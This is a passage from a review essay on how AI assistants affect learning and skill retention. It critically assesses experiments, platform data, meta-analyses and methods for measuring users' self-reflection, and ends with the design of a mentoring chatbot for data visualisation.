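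*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the penalty for revealing answers. In it, 124 graduates solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. They worked unaided for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and then unaided again. One group never had help. The other two could press a button to reveal the correct place of one object, which deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. A solved puzzle earned one point and five reveals settle the whole order, so participants who revealed a complete solution lost half or nine tenths of that point, depending on their group.

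The group with cheap help asked for it about twice as often as the group with expensive help. Wu and colleagues measured skill as the number of objects people placed correctly per minute. This number rose from the first phase to the last by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help.

That is the order premise 2 predicts, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help is significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level, which is a lenient standard. The groups ended up equally accurate, and the people who had been offered cheap help were only slower. The help was simulated and revealed positions without explaining them, so nobody could have used it as a tutor. Of the 82 people who could have bought help, 33 never did.

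Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time on a puzzle working alone before first asking for help improved more, even after the researchers allowed for initial ability. The number of times people asked was not linked to improvement. This, too, is a correlation, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. If it holds up, a student who works on a problem for five minutes and then asks for three hints would tend to improve more than one who asks for a single hint straight away.

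### What people use the assistant for

Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and sort the users by what they had asked for. The table compares each kind of user with the students who had no AI access, in standard deviations. (The remaining 3% of users had chatted about something else.)

| How students used ChatGPT | Share of users | First essay, with AI | Test a week later, unaided | Essay a week later, unaided |
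|---|---|---|---|---|
| To support their own work, mainly with explanations | 61% | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both ways | 27% | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| To do the work for them | 9% | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays but had no advantage a week later. However, there were probably fewer than ten of them, and none of the unaided differences in the table is significant on its own. The clearest result is the large drop in this group's essay quality between the two sessions, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The results of the students who used ChatGPT both ways suggest that having AI write some text need not prevent learning, at least if a student also asks it to explain things.

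Self-selection is a problem here, as it was with Liu and colleagues' hint-seekers. Contractor and Reyes therefore looked for experiments that randomly steered people towards one way of using the same tool, and found six. In four, including the Turkish trial, learners steered towards doing their own work with AI support later scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher. In the fifth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. In the sixth, students learned about as much from a specially designed tutor as from ChatGPT.

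These six experiments are the best reason to think that how people use an assistant affects what they learn, and doesn't just reflect which students were already good. They also make the other explanations seem more compatible. People are more likely to hand over the entire task when complete answers are easy to get, the stakes are low, and they are free to leave early. The worst results come from settings that combine these conditions.

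Asking for explanations can also harm learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes research by Melumad and Yun in which people who learned about a subject from a language model's summaries ended up with shallower knowledge than people who used web search. The searchers had to pull the information together themselves, while the model did this for the other group. The Middlebury students had to write an essay with what they learned, which may have made up for not pulling the information together themselves.

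### Millions of maths problems

Hour-long experiments cannot show what happens when people use AI for years. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian and colleagues looked for long-term effects in the records of ALEKS, an online maths platform that schools and colleges use. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which required students to move things around on a plot. Anything that affected all maths learning equally, such as a change to the platform, should show up in both.

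In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. It did not detectably change among fifth graders, who presumably had less freedom to use AI.

The researchers also analysed a placement test that colleges use to decide which maths course a student may take. Among students who took it under supervision, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have got a problem right, this would lower the figure to about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, as the data are consistent with a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2% to 44%. Among students who took the test unsupervised, the odds rose by 85%.

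Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can easily explain why results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. A single cause, such as a new curriculum, would have moved both in the same direction, but there could be two causes. Students consulting a chatbot during unsupervised tests would explain the rise, and something else could explain the fall, such as weaker reading among students whose schooling the pandemic had interrupted. However, supervised results on the two kinds of problem had not been diverging before ChatGPT appeared, which counts against a separate cause for the fall.

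A bigger weakness is that the study times and test results come from different groups of students, and the records do not show who used AI, so we cannot tell whether the students who rushed through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge this and disclose that four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the loss in Bastani and colleagues' trial were happening in ordinary education.

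### Competitive programmers

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and competitions, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces does not record AI use either, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised. Someone who gets code from an assistant should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick corrections. Yao combined these three measures into a score.

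Most users had no record of competing in two elite contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Among these users, a score one standard deviation higher after ChatGPT's release was associated with a gain in Codeforces rating about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant link among users who had reached the elite contests. Among people who started in the AI era and reached the university contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern did better in the contest, where their teams had no access to AI (p = 0.055).

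Yao suggests that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that the contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, keep the first group out. This is plausible, but there are simpler explanations. A programmer who chooses easy problems also solves them on the first attempt, and would improve slowly with or without AI. A programmer who is improving quickly would also need fewer attempts, and would do well in contests. Yao partly addresses this by showing that the link with contest results was weaker among people who started before AI tools were available. However, the overall change in how people practised does not closely match the release dates of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

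Codeforces ratings are also a doubtful measure of unaided skill. The site's contests are unsupervised, and ratings are relative, so an honest user can fall behind because others cheat. Results from the elite contests avoid this problem, but they cover only a tiny, unusually able minority.

### Keeping a skill at work

Most of this evidence is about people learning something new, but Premise 2 also covers existing abilities that people could lose. The findings on these are mixed. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. When the lawyers later worked without AI, seniors who had used it did better than seniors who had not. Juniors who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or badly. The researchers take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Brynjolfsson and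 colleagues found that workers at a customer-support centre who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it.

The most worrying example comes from endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues report that after clinics introduced AI to help detect these growths, doctors found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Liu and colleagues class this evidence as correlational, since other things may have changed at the same time. The tool pointed out growths during the examination, which gave doctors less reason to search for themselves. This is closer to a direct answer than to a hint, although the tool was not a chatbot.

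The senior patent lawyers could presumably judge an AI-written draft, and doing so kept them using what they knew. An endoscopist who waits for the software to mark a growth does not practice spotting growths. On this reading, experience protects people only while they keep using their skills, as Bjork and Bjork would expect.

### What do the reviews say?

Researchers have also pooled studies in meta-analyses, and the results look very favourable to AI. Aysa Fan cites one that found an average gain of 0.7 standard deviations from using ChatGPT, and another, limited to maths education, that found a gain of 0.42 but also signs of substantial publication bias (disappointing results tend to stay unpublished).

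Many of these averages are untrustworthy. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit by Patrick O'Neill, a community college teacher in Indiana, who checked 14 of the 39 meta-analyses on AI in education. He found impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. Many of the pooled studies had not measured whether AI improved learning. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Other meta-analyses may count work that students did while they still had the assistant, and by that measure the plain chatbot in Turkey would be a success.

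Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments besides their own and found a smaller average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This more careful estimate counts against any general claim that AI harms learning. But as they point out, many experiments test specially designed or restricted systems, which may do better than the chatbots people ordinarily use. Averaging hint-giving tutors with plain chatbots also hides the difference between them, which is the subject of premise 2.

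Walker and colleagues reviewed research on AI in education (covered by Schwartz, 2026, in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Education Week) but did not calculate an average effect. By the end of June 2026, their collection at Stanford held 1,686 papers, of which only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce work for them, but that neither use has consistent effects. Several good studies of AI tutors and hint systems found no benefit over ordinary materials. Maier and colleagues also found no effect of AI access in their own experiment.

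So the evidence supports premise 2 when learners let an assistant do what they need to practise, but it is weak for AI use in general. Little is known about how long the losses or gains last. The Stanford review's strongest evidence of lasting gains comes from tests that students took three days to a week later. Most of the studies in the review took place outside primary and secondary schools.

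## How a lack of self-reflection is measured in conversations

Tests without the assistant show what people can do afterwards, but not what they were thinking while they had help. To find out whether ordinary chatbots discourage self-reflection, or whether a redesigned one encourages it, researchers need to tell when users are examining their own decisions. They can't observe this directly, so they have asked users about it, coded transcripts by hand, used language models to label conversations, and compared people's judgements of themselves with their test scores.

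### What users say about chatbots

The simplest method is to ask users. Before an experiment with people who make data visualisations, Ahn and colleagues had 24 participants rate existing chatbots on a five-point scale. The participants gave chatbots low ratings for encouraging "articulation and self-reflection on design choices", and higher ratings for breaking a complex task into manageable steps and explaining their feedback clearly.

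This item is about what the chatbot does, not whether the user reflects. A designer who weighs up three kinds of chart before she opens ChatGPT could truthfully say that it has never encouraged her to reflect. The item also combines articulation with self-reflection, although a chatbot can encourage one without the other. A chatbot that always asks about a chart's purpose but never suggests comparing it with an alternative encourages only articulation, so there is no obvious rating to give it.

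Participants were also rating chatbots in general, from memory. The same short survey asked them to recall frustrations and conversations that had broken down, which may have brought their worst experiences to mind. Ratings given straight after a conversation avoid some of these problems. After up to ten minutes with ordinary ChatGPT, participants gave it an average of 2.92 out of 5 for making them aware of their own design decisions. This is near the middle of the scale, and the ratings varied widely (standard deviation 1.21), so participants did not all find it lacking.

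### Counting reflection by hand

Transcripts don't depend on anyone's memory. Ahn and colleagues re-examined transcripts of 24 feedback sessions from a study published in 2023. Twelve people had each discussed one of their visualisations twice, once with a human expert and once with ChatGPT, for up to 12 minutes each time. They brought the same questions to both sessions, so the pairs are fairly easy to compare.

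One researcher marked every passage that fitted a codebook, which is a list of behaviours with definitions. The team took many of the codes from cognitive apprenticeship and added others after seeing what the experts did. These are some of the totals across the 12 sessions of each kind:

| Code | What it means | Human experts | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Offering a ready design idea | 23 | 73 |
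| Coaching | Diagnosing the current design | 9 | 5 |
| Scaffolding | Giving partial help, such as a hint or a principle | 32 | 0 |
| Articulating | Getting the user to put goals or reasons into words | 15 | 0 |
| Exploring | Encouraging the user to pursue ideas independently | 4 | 0 |
| Reflecting | Getting the user to compare decisions with alternatives | 3 | 0 |

To check the coding, a second researcher independently coded a random half of the transcripts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79, which researchers usually regard as good. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If two coders agree on a share *p* of passages and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). For example, coders who agreed on 90% of passages, when chance alone would give 52%, would score 0.38 / 0.48, or about 0.79.

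But this kappa covers the whole codebook, and reflecting is a very rare code. The second coder, who had half the transcripts, would on average have seen only one or two of the three reflections, and the coders could have disagreed about all of them with hardly any effect on kappa. The difference between 73 ready suggestions and no scaffolding is much too large to come from careless coding, but the difference between three reflections and none could easily be an accident.

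The experts rarely prompted reflection. There were only three examples, so at least nine of the 12 expert sessions had none. A human expert with 12 minutes also tends to give advice, so ChatGPT's low count partly reflects what usually happens in short feedback sessions. The comparison for articulation is more informative because the experts prompted it 15 times.

The way the team built the codebook also favours the experts a little. The researchers added hints, for example, because they saw experts giving them, so the experts' better scores on hints are not surprising. Articulating and reflecting don't have this problem because they come from the older theory. But both codes record what the mentor gets the user to do. A zero for reflecting means that ChatGPT did not get the user to state a comparison, though the user may still have made one silently.

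### Dialogue acts, turns and words

In their later experiment, Ahn and colleagues studied the users' side of the conversation by coding dialogue acts, which are the functions of utterances regardless of topic. They adapted DAMSL (Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers), a scheme that linguists and computer scientists developed in the 1990s for conversation in general. The table gives the share of users' utterances in each category when they talked to ordinary ChatGPT. The examples are invented.

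| Dialogue act | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Giving facts | "The data covers 15 kinds of fuel." | 22.9% |
| Giving an opinion or goal | "I want readers to see that coal fell." | 12.9% |
| Requesting information | "Why would a line chart be better?" | 19.3% |
| Answering a question | "It's for policymakers." | 0.7% |
| Accepting a suggestion | "OK, let's try that." | 6.4% |
| Other | | 37.9% |

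Users almost never answered a question, which fits the complaint that people get answers from chatbots without having to explain themselves. But the coding scheme has no category for reflection. Stating a goal ("I want readers to see that coal fell") and comparing a decision with an alternative ("I stacked the areas, but a line might show the fall better") would both count as opinions. More than a third of utterances fit none of the five named categories, so these figures don't capture much of what users did.

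Ahn and colleagues report no kappa for this coding. Two researchers discussed their labels until they agreed, then used language models to check them. Discussion is a sensible way to settle on labels, but it does not show how often two people would independently choose the same one.

Counting turns and words avoids disputes about categories, but both counts are ambiguous. Conversations with ordinary ChatGPT averaged 3.1 turns. A short conversation may mean that the user accepted the first reply without thinking or that the reply was good, while a long one may reflect curiosity or a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding. The word counts are also reported inconsistently. According to the paper's text, users wrote an average of 67 words with ordinary ChatGPT and the chatbot wrote 287, but the table reverses these figures. The text is more plausible, since chatbots usually write more than their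 users.

### Labels from language models

Labeling thousands of conversations by hand would take months, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. Maier and colleagues also needed labels while their experiment was running, because some participants earned fewer points on a fraction problem if they asked for more help. Their classifier uses the four levels described earlier: no use of the AI, guidance, an intermediate result, and the complete answer.

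The classifier first uses a program to find every number in the conversation and convert it to an exact fraction. The program checks whether the number belongs to the original problem, an intermediate step or the final answer, and records whether the participant or the assistant stated it first. A language model then uses this record and the conversation to label what the participant's latest message requests. The model labels what the assistant supplied in a separate pass, so a person who asks for a hint isn't counted as an answer offloader just because the assistant gives the solution. The classifier then assigns each problem the highest level that the participant requested on it.

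Maier and colleagues wrote the classifier's rules using 198 synthetic dialogues, then tested it on another 198 that they had set aside. It gave the intended label every time, so its true error rate on such dialogues is probably below about 1.5%. However, this is only indirect evidence of how accurately it labels the 3,969 real messages that participants sent in the experiment, which included typing mistakes and half-finished thoughts.

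Even a classifier that follows its rules perfectly can also give different kinds of behaviour the same label. One participant asked how to work a problem out, while another typed three lines of correct working and had the assistant confirm each one. Both got the label "guided help", although only the second had shown that she could do the problem. A participant who enters a final value without any working counts as requesting the complete answer, presumably because people could otherwise get the answer by guessing. But this rule also applies to someone who has done the work on paper and wants to check it.

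Anthropic has applied automatic labels on a much larger scale. For an analysis published in April 2025, the company started with a million conversations from people with university email addresses and kept 574,740 about academic work, all from an 18-day period, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. Anthropic's tool, Clio, uses AI models to label and group conversations so that staff need not read them (Tamkin et al., 2024).

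Anthropic sorted the conversations into four types by whether they were direct or collaborative and whether they involved solving problems or producing content. *Empowering Educators* (Peters, 2025) describes direct problem solving as seeking straightforward answers to academic questions. Each type made up 23% to 29% of conversations, and the two direct types together made up 47%.

The percentage is a share of conversations with Claude, and most studying happens elsewhere, so it doesn't show that students avoid thinking about nearly half of their work. If a student writes for two hours and stops once to ask Claude for the date of a treaty, the data include that one direct conversation but not the two hours of writing. The sample also overrepresents computer science students, who made up 38.6% of the users but only 5.4% of students in the United States.

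Aysa Fan adds that the analysis sorted conversations by the kind of thinking students handed over. Creating made up 39.8% and analysing 30.2%, well ahead of simpler work such as remembering facts. However, an expert who can judge what Claude creates for her would get the same label as a beginner who can't. Fan points out that none of the usage data she reviews records what the user already knows.

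Results also depend on what researchers ask the model to look for. In a system for outside researchers, Anthropic has Claude answer a set of questions about each conversation, and software tallies the multiple-choice and numerical replies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that a Stanford team used Claude conversations to study which roles people keep when they work with AI. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted. This can be consistent with the 47% figure because a user can set the direction and make a direct request at the same time. For example, a student does both by telling Claude to write 500 words on the causes of the First World War, in a formal tone and with two quotations.

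Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring critical thought. The company looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something such as a document or a program, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Finished-looking work may discourage scrutiny, but Anthropic notes that users may have evaluated the work outside the conversation, such as by running the program or showing the document to a colleague.

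Anthropic also found that users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they built on earlier replies. Part of this difference may arise because the labels record only whether a behaviour occurs at least once, and longer conversations give it more chances to occur. A user can also question Claude's reasoning without questioning her own, for example by challenging every claim in a draft but never considering whether her plan for the essay makes sense.

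### Judging one's own performance

Researchers can also test how well people judge their own ability, without analysing the conversation. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, participants practised ten fraction problems and then predicted how many of six test problems they would solve without help. The researchers subtracted this prediction from the actual score and called the result metacognitive accuracy. Zero means the prediction was exact, and a positive number means the person did better than they predicted.

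After each test problem, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used these ratings to calculate metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from the wrong ones. They measured it as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer got a higher rating than every wrong one.

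Suppose a student predicts five correct answers and gets four. Her accuracy score is −1, so she was slightly overconfident. Her confidence ratings were 90, 80, 70 and 60 for her right answers, and 70 and 40 for her wrong ones. Of the eight possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher rating in six, the wrong answer has the higher rating in one, and one is tied. A tie counts as half, so her AUC is 6.5 / 8, or about 0.81. It is useful to measure both because she overestimated her total but could tell fairly well which answers were likely to be wrong.

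In the experiment, every group underestimated its performance on average, by between 0.53 and 0.93 problems. In the Turkish trial, by contrast, students who had practised with AI overestimated how much they had learned. Maier and colleagues showed participants the correct solution after every practice problem and told those with an assistant that they would lose it for the test, so these participants had more reason to predict cautiously. Individual errors were large, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 problems, but overestimates partly cancelled out underestimates in the averages.

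Average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.76. It can't be calculated for anyone who got every problem right or every problem wrong, which excluded 303 of the 704 participants. The sensitivity results therefore leave out the strongest and weakest performers, including any beginners with no correct answers, whose self-knowledge might be a particular concern.

Neither measure differed significantly between the groups, even though feedback about how people used the assistant reduced their answer offloading. Perhaps the feedback changed what people did without making them better judges of their own ability. Or six problems may be too few to reveal an improvement.

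These measures have the advantage of assessing the person rather than the chat. But knowing how well one will do is only the monitoring part of metacognition. The student in the example might predict her score exactly without asking whether there was a better way to solve the problems.

### One exchange, coded every way

Suppose the same student had been practising on (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, with the problem on the screen beside the chat. She asks, "how do i start this?" The assistant tells her to start with the bracket and asks why she can't subtract the numerators yet. She replies, "because the pieces are different sizes". She then solves the problem on paper twice, once by multiplying everything out and once by cancelling first, and decides cancelling is quicker. She types only "5/16?", and the assistant confirms the answer.

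| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Rating of whether the assistant encourages articulation and self-reflection | Perhaps 3 out of 5, because it asked for a reason but not for a comparison |
| Hand-coding with the design codebook | One case of articulating, none of reflecting |
| Dialogue acts | Two requests for information and one answer |
| Turns and words | Three turns and 12 words from the student |
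| Offloading classifier | Complete answer, the highest level |
| Anthropic's types of student conversation | Probably collaborative problem solving |
| Questioning the assistant's reasoning | Absent |
| Predicted and actual test score | Overconfident by one problem |
| Confidence in right and wrong answers | AUC of about 0.81 |

The offloading classifier puts her in the same category as someone who demands the solution, because her last message is a value with no working. Anthropic's labels would probably put her among the more engaged students. The codebook records the reason she gave, but none of the measures records her comparison of two methods, which is the only real self-reflection in the example.

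A different student could produce the same transcript by copying the remark about pieces from a classmate and getting 5/16 from a calculator. Any method based only on the transcript would give both students the same rating. His test score would probably show that he hadn't understood the problem, but not what he was thinking during the chat.

### Silence and prompted answers

People often have reasons that they don't type. Participants in Ahn and colleagues' experiment explained their visualisations and goals to a researcher before using either chatbot, so a participant who told ChatGPT nothing about her goals had already put them into words minutes earlier. In the 2023 sessions, one participant said she had written little to ChatGPT because she did not know whether more detail would get her better answers. What people write depends on what they think the chatbot can use, so a transcript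 with little detail may reflect low expectations of the chatbot rather than a lack of thought.

The opposite mistake is to treat everything people write as a sign of thinking. The assistant that Ahn and colleagues designed asked an average of 2.4 follow-up questions per reply, compared with 0.7 for ordinary ChatGPT, and answers rose from 0.7% of users' utterances to 8.6%. The researchers take this as confirmation of deep cognitive engagement, but people answer more questions when they are asked more. A user who replies "It's for policymakers" may have just thought hard about her audience or may have known it for months, and her reply counts as an answer in both cases.

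Opinions and goals, the category closest to articulated reasoning, made up almost the same share with the new assistant (12.4%) as with ChatGPT (12.9%). Users of the new assistant probably still expressed more of them in total, because their conversations were twice as long. These figures are weak evidence that the new assistant got people to think more, although they do show that it got them to say more.

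### The help offered and the work done

Aysa Fan distinguishes the help an interface offers (*Z*) from the mental work a user does (*A*), which helps to explain these problems. She regards labels such as "direct" as only rough indications of *A*.

She also treats *A* as a profile rather than a single amount. In the fractions example, the assistant did some of the planning when it sent the student to the bracket. The student produced all the numbers, and she and the assistant shared the checking. A label such as "complete answer" reduces all of this to one level and is badly wrong here.

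Fan proposes checking whether a measure of mental work still varies among people who all have the same version of an assistant. If it only separates users of a hint-giving assistant from users of an answer-giving one, it is measuring the interface. The count of answered questions is open to this objection because it depends heavily on how many questions the assistant asks. The codes for articulating and reflecting are also open to it when used to evaluate Ahn and colleagues' new assistant. That assistant was instructed to use those techniques, so higher counts may mainly show that it followed its instructions.

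The offloading classifier does better on this test. Of the 137 people who had Maier and colleagues' assistant without feedback or special scoring, 39% requested at least one complete answer. In the researchers' statistical model, which covered all the groups with an assistant, lasting differences between people accounted for 82% of the variation in offloading that the condition and the problem did not explain. The label therefore reflects differences between users as well as the software.

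The classifier is a good measure of what people request, but how much they reason can only be inferred from those requests. Participants who requested complete answers more often did worse on the later test. This could be because the requests replaced practice, or because people who are bad at fractions ask for more answers and also get lower scores.

A better measure would need labels for the parts of the work, checked against human judgement. Fan tried to classify descriptions of job tasks by the kind of thinking they involve, using only the main verb. Agreement was high between two people who read the full descriptions (a kappa of 0.80), but much lower between them and the verb method (0.49). A classifier that treats "explain" as a sign of curiosity and "write" as a sign of delegation could be similarly unreliable.

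Fan also wants researchers to connect each person's conversations with how that person later performs on the same topics without AI. One public dataset could in principle be used for this, since it contains the chatbot conversations and course grades of 181 university students. The students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they could not. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI. She recommends that researchers design the tests for this comparison from the start and also measure what students can do beforehand.

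Even then, silent reflection would be missing from the record. Researchers could capture some of it by having people think aloud while they work. Fan notes that software can now transcribe such recordings and find signs that learners are directing their own thinking, which makes the method practical for larger studies. Thinking aloud would have revealed the student's comparison of her two ways of multiplying fractions. But a user who has to explain each choice aloud is already being prompted to articulate, so the measurement could produce some of the reflection it is meant to detect.

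## Asking users to articulate their decisions

A designer asked to explain why she stacked the areas in her chart may discover that she has no good reason. Premise 3 relies on requests like this to make users do some reasoning. Psychologists were testing such requests long before chatbots, mostly on students reading textbooks and studying solved problems.

### Why explaining might help

Self-explanation means explaining new material to oneself, for instance by working out causes and connections that a text leaves unstated. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) describes a 1989 study in which Chi and colleagues observed students working through solved problems. The successful students more often linked a step to a general principle and worked out when the step would apply. This doesn't show that explaining helped them, because better students may explain more.

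In 1994 Chi and colleagues asked 8th-grade students to explain each line of a text about the circulatory system, while other students read each line twice. The students who explained learned more, but they spent almost twice as long on the text. Students who needed more time could come back for another session, so some may have benefited from spreading out their study.

Explaining could help by exposing gaps and mistakes. A student may read that blood goes from the heart to the lungs without being told why. To explain that line, the student must infer that the blood picks up oxygen there. A student who believes the heart pumps blood around the body in a single loop may notice that the line doesn't fit. Mistakes are harder to notice than gaps because a wrong picture can be coherent. More than half of the students in the 1994 study had a coherent but wrong picture of the circulation.

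A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and four colleagues combines 69 comparisons involving 5,917 learners. Learners who were prompted or told to explain scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on average than those who were not (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). Most of the comparison groups got no extra help. In six studies the comparison group got a ready-made explanation, which is closer to what a chatbot provides, and the advantage was 0.35 standard deviations.

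Producing an explanation seems to help learners somewhat more than receiving one, though individual studies disagree. In one study that Bisra describes, learners drew better inferences when they received explanations than when they produced them. In another, by Cho and Jonassen, the two methods worked equally well, and learners did better when they compared their own explanation with a ready-made one. An assistant could do the same by asking for the user's reasons first and then giving its own answer for comparison.

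The type of request may also matter:

| What learners had to do | Comparisons | Average advantage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Define or elaborate a concept | 13 | 0.87 |
| Explain part of the material, such as a paragraph | 12 | 0.68 |
| Justify someone else's decision | 8 | 0.43 |
| Justify their own choice or decision | 20 | 0.42 |
| Explain their own planning or performance | 3 | 0.19 (not significant) |

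Asking a designer why she stacked the areas means asking her to justify her own choice, so 0.42 is the most relevant figure. But the rows come from different studies with different subjects and tests, and only the top and bottom rows clearly differ from each other.

Time is a bigger problem for interpreting these results, because explaining takes longer than reading and 47 of the 69 comparisons did not report whether the groups spent equal time. In the five where the groups' times did not detectably differ, the advantage of explaining was 0.41. McEldoon and colleagues gave their comparison group extra maths problems to fill the time, and found little difference between explaining and practising. Either would probably be an improvement for a student who would otherwise copy an answer.

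The students in these studies were mostly explaining correct material, whereas a designer who justifies her own chart may be defending a mistake. Chi distinguishes explaining to oneself from explaining to someone else. A user answering a chatbot's question may write the information she thinks it needs, which could be quite different from what she needs to work out.

Bisra's own experiment suggests that prompts should leave learners some freedom in what they explain. 126 people recruited online read short passages. Some received general prompts to explain, some received prompts about specific content, and some received none. Those with general prompts did best on short questions about the passage, though all groups recalled about the same amount of it. General prompts may work better because readers can explain whatever they find unclear.

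### Cognitive apprenticeship

An apprentice tailor can watch the master cut the cloth, but an apprentice mathematician cannot watch a teacher think. Collins, Brown and Newman developed cognitive apprenticeship in the 1980s to deal with this problem. The teacher deliberately makes her thinking visible, sets tasks in contexts that make sense to students, and varies them so that students see which ideas carry over. The model has six teaching methods, shown here with invented remarks about a map of energy sources:

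| Method | What the mentor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Does the task and explains the thinking behind it | "I'd decide which fuels matter most, then give only those strong colours." |
| Coaching | Watches the learner's attempt and comments on it | "Readers will struggle to tell these fifteen colours apart." |
| Scaffolding | Gives partial help and withdraws it as the learner improves | "Which of these fuels belong together?" |
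| Articulation | Gets the learner to state knowledge, goals or reasons | "What should readers learn from this map?" |
| Reflection | Gets the learner to compare her approach with someone else's | "A colleague used bars for the same data. What does each version make easier to see?" |
| Exploration | Encourages the learner to choose and pursue her own problems | "Pick another chart in your report and decide what needs fixing." |

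An ordinary chatbot mostly offers modelling, and even that is incomplete if it gives the solution without the thinking. *Observing Without Doing*, a 2025 study, describes what can happen when learners get little else. In it, 14 programming students thought aloud while working on three tasks with any resources they liked. Many paid close attention to expert-level solutions from language models but skipped the stages that would have taught them to solve problems independently. The researchers call this pseudo-apprenticeship. They also found that how students intended to use the models, how they used them, and how they believed they had used them often differed.

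### Turning the methods into a prompt

Ahn and colleagues tried to add the missing methods by changing a chatbot's instructions. Their assistant, DesignMentor, is a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT with its own written instructions and reference files. They based the instructions on seven guidelines:

1. Lead the user through a complete feedback session instead of waiting for questions.
2. Begin by clarifying the user's goals and agreeing on what to discuss.
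3. Make expert reasoning visible by explaining the thinking behind advice, linking it to general principles and giving real examples.
4. Diagnose the design first, then give hints, and show a solution only when necessary.
5. Praise what works, acknowledge difficulties and check that the user has understood.
6. Describe what is in the user's chart before giving feedback on it.
7. Tell the user which stage the session has reached.

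The researchers added the last two after five people tried an early version. These testers found the conversation hard to follow, and they doubted the advice when the assistant had not first shown that it understood their chart.

A session has three phases. The user first explains her goals, her audience and her questions. She and the assistant then discuss the questions one at a time. Finally, she compares the new ideas with her current design and plans what to do next. Under the instructions, the second phase should not start until the user has explained the reasons for her design, and the third should not start until she has begun to come up with her own ideas.

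Ahn and colleagues describe the fourth guideline as a way to fade support gradually, but within a session it increases support. The user gets a diagnosis, then a hint, and then perhaps a finished idea, so a user who stays vague for long enough could get a direct answer. In cognitive apprenticeship, support fades as the learner becomes more competent, which usually takes many tasks.

The published instructions also contain a mistake that may have weakened the third phase, in which users are supposed to reflect. The scripted opening line for that phase repeats the purposes of the first two, which are to clarify users' goals and diagnose their design.

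### The energy map

The researchers illustrated how a session should go with a scenario based on a question from an online visualisation forum. Sarah, a data analyst at an energy consulting firm, has made a world map of power capacity with a pie chart of fuel types for each continent. She vaguely feels that the colours are wrong and wants to know what else she could improve.

DesignMentor outlines the session, describes the map, and asks Sarah about her goal, her audience and what readers should take away. She realises she has never decided whether the map should show geographic patterns, compare fuels or draw attention to the lack of renewable energy. The assistant then restates her two questions and starts with colour.

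The assistant points out that fifteen colours are hard to tell apart and don't separate renewables from other fuels. It then suggests the principle of giving related categories related colours. Sarah worries that broad groups would hide the dominant fuels, so the assistant suggests grouping some fuels while keeping the most important distinctions. This reminds her that other charts use conventional colours, such as purple for nuclear power, and she asks about doing the same. The assistant proposes a full scheme only after this exchange, with greens and blues for renewables, purple for nuclear, and browns and greys for fossil fuels.

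Sarah is more defensive about the pie charts because she has spent a lot of time on them. The assistant explains that pie charts make it hard for readers to compare fuels across continents, and suggests bars. She considers several kinds and chooses a set of small bar charts. In the last phase, the assistant asks how the redesign compares with her current version and what it would do for her audience. She answers that policymakers could see which regions need investment and journalists could explain regional differences more easily.

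Sarah reasons more here than she would if she read a checklist. She notices that her goal is unclear, objects to the first suggestion, remembers a useful convention and chooses the new chart type. But the assistant finds both faults and supplies the principles for fixing them. If Sarah wants to learn to spot a bad colour scheme herself, the assistant has done some of the reasoning she most needs to practise. And because the researchers invented her replies, the scenario shows only how they hope people will respond.

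### The comparison with ChatGPT

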